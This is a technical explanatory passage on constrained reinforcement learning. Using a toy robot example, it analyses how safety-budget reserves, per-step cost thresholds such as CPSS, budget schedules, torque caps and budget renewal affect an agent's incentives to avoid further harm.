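The filter in the minimum cost-to-go rule removes the simplest form of this incentive, because a robot with no budget left cannot choose a fast step, but it still allows gambles. With 2 units left, an action with a 10% chance of costing 15 has an expected cost of 1.5 and passes. The estimate also assumes that the agent will minimise cost from then on, so the filter allows more risks when the rescue is better. A designer could penalise the task policy for all the cost that follows its decisions, including cost during a rescue. But the penalty would have to outweigh the reward from the gamble,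 and choosing its size means setting the exchange rate between reward and cost that the switch was supposed to avoid.

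## Keeping a reserve, tightening early and renewing the budget

A designer can avoid setting that exchange rate by changing the budget instead of the reward. The simplest change is to train the agent with a safety budget below the true limit, so that the budget runs out before the harm becomes unacceptable.

### Training to a smaller budget

Suppose the robot's true limit is 4, and the designer trains it under a flat penalty with a budget of 1, leaving a reserve of 3. The robot's best plan is then one fast step and nine careful ones, for a reward of 12 instead of 18, so each unit of reserve lowers the reward by 2. If somebody walks into the robot on step five, adding a cost of 3, the total cost is 4, which is within the true limit.

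However, z is now −3, so the robot receives the same penalty for the last five steps whatever it does. If it finishes fast, the total rises to 9. The reserve has delayed the point at which the robot exceeds the true limit, but the robot still has no incentive to slow down. A larger reserve would not be enough either. Even a robot trained with a budget of zero would end at 8, twice the true limit, if it went fast for five steps after the bump.

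The designer can also delay the robot's indifference by holding the reserve back and adding it to z after an accident. The bump takes z to −3, the reserve brings it back to 0, and the robot again has a reason to finish carefully. A second bump would leave the robot over budget with no reserve left.

Under a Lagrangian method, keeping a reserve can also raise λ, the penalty on harm. With a budget of 12, the robot's λ fell to zero. Training to a budget of 8 instead makes the limit bind and pushes λ towards 2.

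*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) sets the size of the reserve from the cost measured during training. Once reward and cost have levelled off, the algorithm compares average cost with the desired limit and, if cost is too high, lowers the training budget in proportion to the excess. With a desired limit of 4, an average cost of 5 and a proportional gain of 0.5, the budget falls by 0.5. This corrects for an agent that regularly exceeds the limit, but it does little about rare accidents because they hardly change the average.

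An agent that must stay within its budget while learning needs some slack from the start. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes OptPess-LP, the first algorithm guaranteed to stay within the budget during learning. It requires a known baseline policy whose expected cost is below the budget, and the guarantee covers only expected cost.

### A cost limit for every step

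Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the whole budget over the episode instead of setting part of it aside. The system, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), checks each action that a trained policy proposes against a threshold:

τ = g × R / (T − t + ε).

R is the remaining budget, T − t is the number of steps left, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor g, which is above 0 and at most 1, shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. CPSS carries out an action if its predicted cost is at most τ and otherwise substitutes a fallback action.

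For the robot, take g as 1 and ignore ε. The first threshold is 4/10, or 0.4, so CPSS blocks a fast step, which costs 1. Each careful step leaves the same budget for fewer steps, so the threshold rises, reaching 1 with four steps left. The robot then goes fast four times and earns the same 18 as before, but it keeps its whole budget through the first six steps. A bump on step five would leave it with 1 unit instead of −1. CPSS would then allow only careful steps until the last one, which could be fast, and the episode would end with a total cost of exactly 4.

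In the CPSS formula, the budget part of the threshold falls only after a step uses more of the budget than the threshold allows, although Tomashevskiy describes the threshold as tightening while the budget shrinks. If every step stays within the threshold, the budget per remaining step stays the same or grows. Apart from changes in traffic, CPSS is therefore strict from the start and becomes stricter only after a step exceeds the threshold.

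By Theorem 1 in the paper, every action CPSS carries out meets the threshold if a fallback action with a cost at or below τ always exists. By Theorem 2, the total cost then stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. This condition easily fails, as it does in the robot's plan, where the thresholds add up to about 7.4. The total cost still stays within the budget, because every action meets its threshold and no threshold is larger than the remaining budget.

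Theorem 3 bounds the loss of reward. If CPSS intervenes with probability at most η at each step, and each substitution changes that step's reward by at most Δ, the discounted return changes by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ). With η at 5%, Δ at 2 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 10.

These results depend on accurate cost predictions. The robot's bump happened on a careful step with a predicted cost of zero, so CPSS would not have stopped it.

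### What CPSS allows when the budget is gone

When R is zero, the threshold is also zero, and CPSS accepts only actions with no predicted cost. When R is negative, the threshold is negative too. No action has a negative cost, so CPSS rejects every proposal and uses the fallback for the rest of the episode. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because no fallback can meet a negative threshold.

Tomashevskiy does not discuss this case. In the driving tests, though, the fallback is the action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle, so after an overspend CPSS minimises that risk one step at a time. This is better than being indifferent to further risk, although the robot in the busy doorway would stay there. CPSS is applied after training, so the policy cannot learn to overspend in order to trigger the fallback.

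Whether a suitable fallback exists depends on what the budget measures. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) separates resource budgets from safety constraints for this reason. Doing nothing uses no resource, so a system can always stay within a resource budget by blocking other actions. Collisions and unsafe temperatures depend on random events, so blocking actions may not prevent them. The guarantees in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), which also derives step limits from the remaining budget, hold only if a safe action or a workable fallback exists.

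Tomashevskiy ran the same driving policy with and without CPSS in a simulator. In a highway-merging task, CPSS lowered the average collision rate from 11.2% to 1.2% across four levels of change in the traffic. At the highest level, the rate was 2.5% without CPSS and 2.0% with it, but this small difference may come from a misprint. At the three levels with changing traffic, the paper lists minimum distances of 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41 for the policy without CPSS, and collision rates of 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. The digits are nearly the same, so at least one of the tables probably contains errors.

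The tests also don't include a fixed threshold for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from tracking the budget. The results don't show behaviour before and after depletion separately.

### Raising the budget during training

Simmer changes the budget between rounds of training. It starts with a small budget and works up to the target, using one of two controllers. The first is a PI controller, which works like the PID method for λ but without the derivative term. It follows a planned series of reference budgets and calculates an error, e, which is the current reference minus the measured cost. The budget then changes by

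K_p × e + K_i × (sum of recent errors),

up to a maximum step. In the pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues set K_p to 0.01 and K_i to 0.005. If cost has been 2 below the reference for ten epochs, the basic version raises the budget by 0.12.

The second controller uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from experience. It needs a list of possible budgets but no timetable. After each epoch, it can lower, hold or raise the budget. Its reward is largest for lowering the budget when cost is well above it and for raising the budget when cost is well below it. When cost is close to the budget, holding and raising earn the same reward.

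A small starting budget acts as a temporary reserve. If the target is 4 and the current budget is 1, an episode with a cost of 3 exceeds the current budget but not the target. By the time the budget reaches 4, the agent has had time to learn which actions are most harmful. Sootla and colleagues note that raising the budget in stages takes more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. They also assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the list.

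The schedule changes where z starts but keeps Sauté's flat penalty, so it does not affect what the agent should do after a violation. Sootla and colleagues' objective for the schedule, unlike the penalty, does depend on the size of a violation. It adds up how far each epoch's cost exceeds the target, but the controller can respond only after the epoch is over.

A graded penalty would make the small early budgets more useful. They run out often, so the agent would practice limiting further harm while much of it was still below the target.

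### Limiting the damage from a violation

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, limit how much damage a violation can do. They study a robot arm that has learned a task in simulation and must adapt to new conditions. Its expected damage is at most the share of time steps in which it breaks a safety rule, p, times the most damage it can do when it breaks the rule. They assume that this maximum is proportional to a cap on the motors' torque, or turning force. With suitable units, the condition is

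p × torque cap ≤ D,

where D is the damage limit. If D is 0.5, an arm that breaks the rule half the time gets a cap of 1, and an arm that breaks it a quarter of the time gets a cap of 2.

The cap starts low. After each batch of trials, the algorithm sets it to D divided by a pessimistic forecast of p, which counts every newly possible torque and every change in the policy as unsafe. In simulation, expected damage exceeded the limit when Held and colleagues left out either assumption. They also had a physical robot swirl a full cup of almonds for about eight minutes, and it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the method and 18.2 without torque limits.

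(Their reward combines a reserve with a graded penalty. It subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the cup's tilt, starting well before the angle at which the cup might spill.)

The cap applies whatever the policy outputs, so it would also restrain an indifferent agent. Held and colleagues adjust it only between batches, but a designer could lower it within an episode when the budget runs out. For our robot, this could mean disabling the fast step when z is negative, so the robot would finish carefully under any of the training designs.

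The cap must still let the robot move. Because of friction in the physical arm, Held and colleagues started with a cap of 1.8, above the expected-damage limit D of 1.3. With that cap, expected damage stayed within the limit only if the arm broke the rule less than about 72% of the time.

### Giving the agent a fresh allowance

Renewing the budget gives an overspent agent a reason to avoid further cost again. Suppose the designer resets z to 2 after the bump. The ordinary reward returns, and the robot takes two more fast steps and then three careful ones, for a total cost of 7. Resetting z to zero works better because the robot still earns reward for careful steps, and so completes its delivery, but a fast step would bring back the penalty. The total cost then stays at 5.

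This can work even if the robot never trained with resets. The policy receives z from the wrapper, so an operator can have the wrapper pass zero whenever the true value is negative. (OmniSafe's cut-off treats zero as over the limit, so there the number would have to be slightly above zero.) The policy then acts as it learned to with an empty budget, when training strongly favoured careful steps. It may still behave badly if it never encountered similar surroundings with so little budget left.

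An agent that learns to expect renewal has less reason to protect its first budget. Consider again the shortcut on the first step, which earns 3 instead of 1 but has probability p of a collision that exceeds the budget. The robot is careful at every other step. Without renewal, a collision leads to ten penalties of 10, for a total of −100. If renewal follows immediately, the robot receives one penalty and then nine rewards of 1, for a total of −1. If renewal follows with probability q, the shortcut is worth taking when

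p < 2 / (112 − 99q).

| Probability of renewal, q | Highest collision risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 15.4% |

Economists have studied this problem in firms that expect the state to cover their losses. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) examines such firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China. It argues that a firm's budget constraint softens as outside help seems more likely, and that firms with soft constraints respond less to prices. The robot similarly responds less to the penalty.

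In a later study also called *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) adds that single bailouts do not create the problem by themselves. This is encouraging for trained agents because their expectations come from training. If the budget is never renewed during training, an operator can renew it after an accident without having weakened the agent's earlier caution. This no longer holds if the agent later trains on episodes that include a renewal.

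### Renewal on a schedule

Renewing the budget at fixed times weakens the first budget less than renewing it right after a breach, because the agent cannot bring renewal forward by overspending. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) renews budgets this way, in cycles that can last from a year to a structure's whole life, and shows the agent how much is left in the current cycle. If the robot gets 2 units for every five steps, a collision on the first step leads to five penalties and then five ordinary rewards. The shortcut is then worth taking at a risk of up to 3.5%, compared with 15.4% when renewal immediately follows a breach.

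Fixed cycles let the robot take two fast steps at the end of one cycle and two more at the start of the next. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) avoids this by applying the limit to every overlapping stretch of a given length. With a limit of two fast steps in any five, the robot would have to follow two consecutive fast steps with three careful ones. But the paper assumes that the agent's actions alone determine whether it meets the limit, so it doesn't account for accidents.

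Clearing the overspend at each renewal also means that its size doesn't matter. The designer can avoid this by adding to z and carrying over any remaining overspend. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) studies budgets that grow by a fixed amount each round, in problems where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and costs. Suppose z rises by 0.4 at every step, and the robot has five steps left when z is −1. If it is careful, z becomes positive on the third step and the ordinary reward returns, for a total of −17. If it goes fast, it stays over budget and receives −50.

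The penalty is still flat, but careful steps now shorten the time for which it applies. A larger overspend takes longer to work off, so further harm once again increases the total penalty. This holds only while the robot can get back within budget before the episode ends. With five steps left and an overspend of more than 2, it cannot, so it again has no incentive to avoid further harm.

The same paper mentions that a learner can skip early rounds to build up a reserve against later violations. If the robot started with no reserve and saved 0.4 units per careful step, it would need eight such steps to cover one bump.

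Other work lets the agent's choices refill the budget. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) starts from a model in which the process stops when a resource runs out, and also lets resources increase. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022) leaves the learner only one available option whenever any resource falls below 1, but a robot with working motors would need an outside mechanism to remove its other options.

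### Renewal that the agent has to reach

*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) studies budgets that reset only in certain places. In its example, a simulated drone flies without satellite navigation. The drone's position error grows as it flies and resets when it reaches a visual landmark.

Cherenson and colleagues' planner looks for the longest stretch of the intended route after which the drone can still safely reach a known landmark within its error budget. If it finds none, the drone continues with the last approved plan, which ends at a landmark. They prove that if the first plan is valid, the drone never exceeds its budget. The proof assumes that the planner has accurate models of how the drone moves and how quickly the error grows, and that the drone can remain in the renewal area after reaching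 it.

A drone that renews its error budget at a landmark gains nothing by using the budget up early, because it must reach the landmark before the budget runs out. The landmark also corrects the error that the budget measures. By contrast, resetting a collision budget changes a robot's incentives but does not undo injuries from earlier collisions, so the designer should keep a separate total of harm that is never reset.
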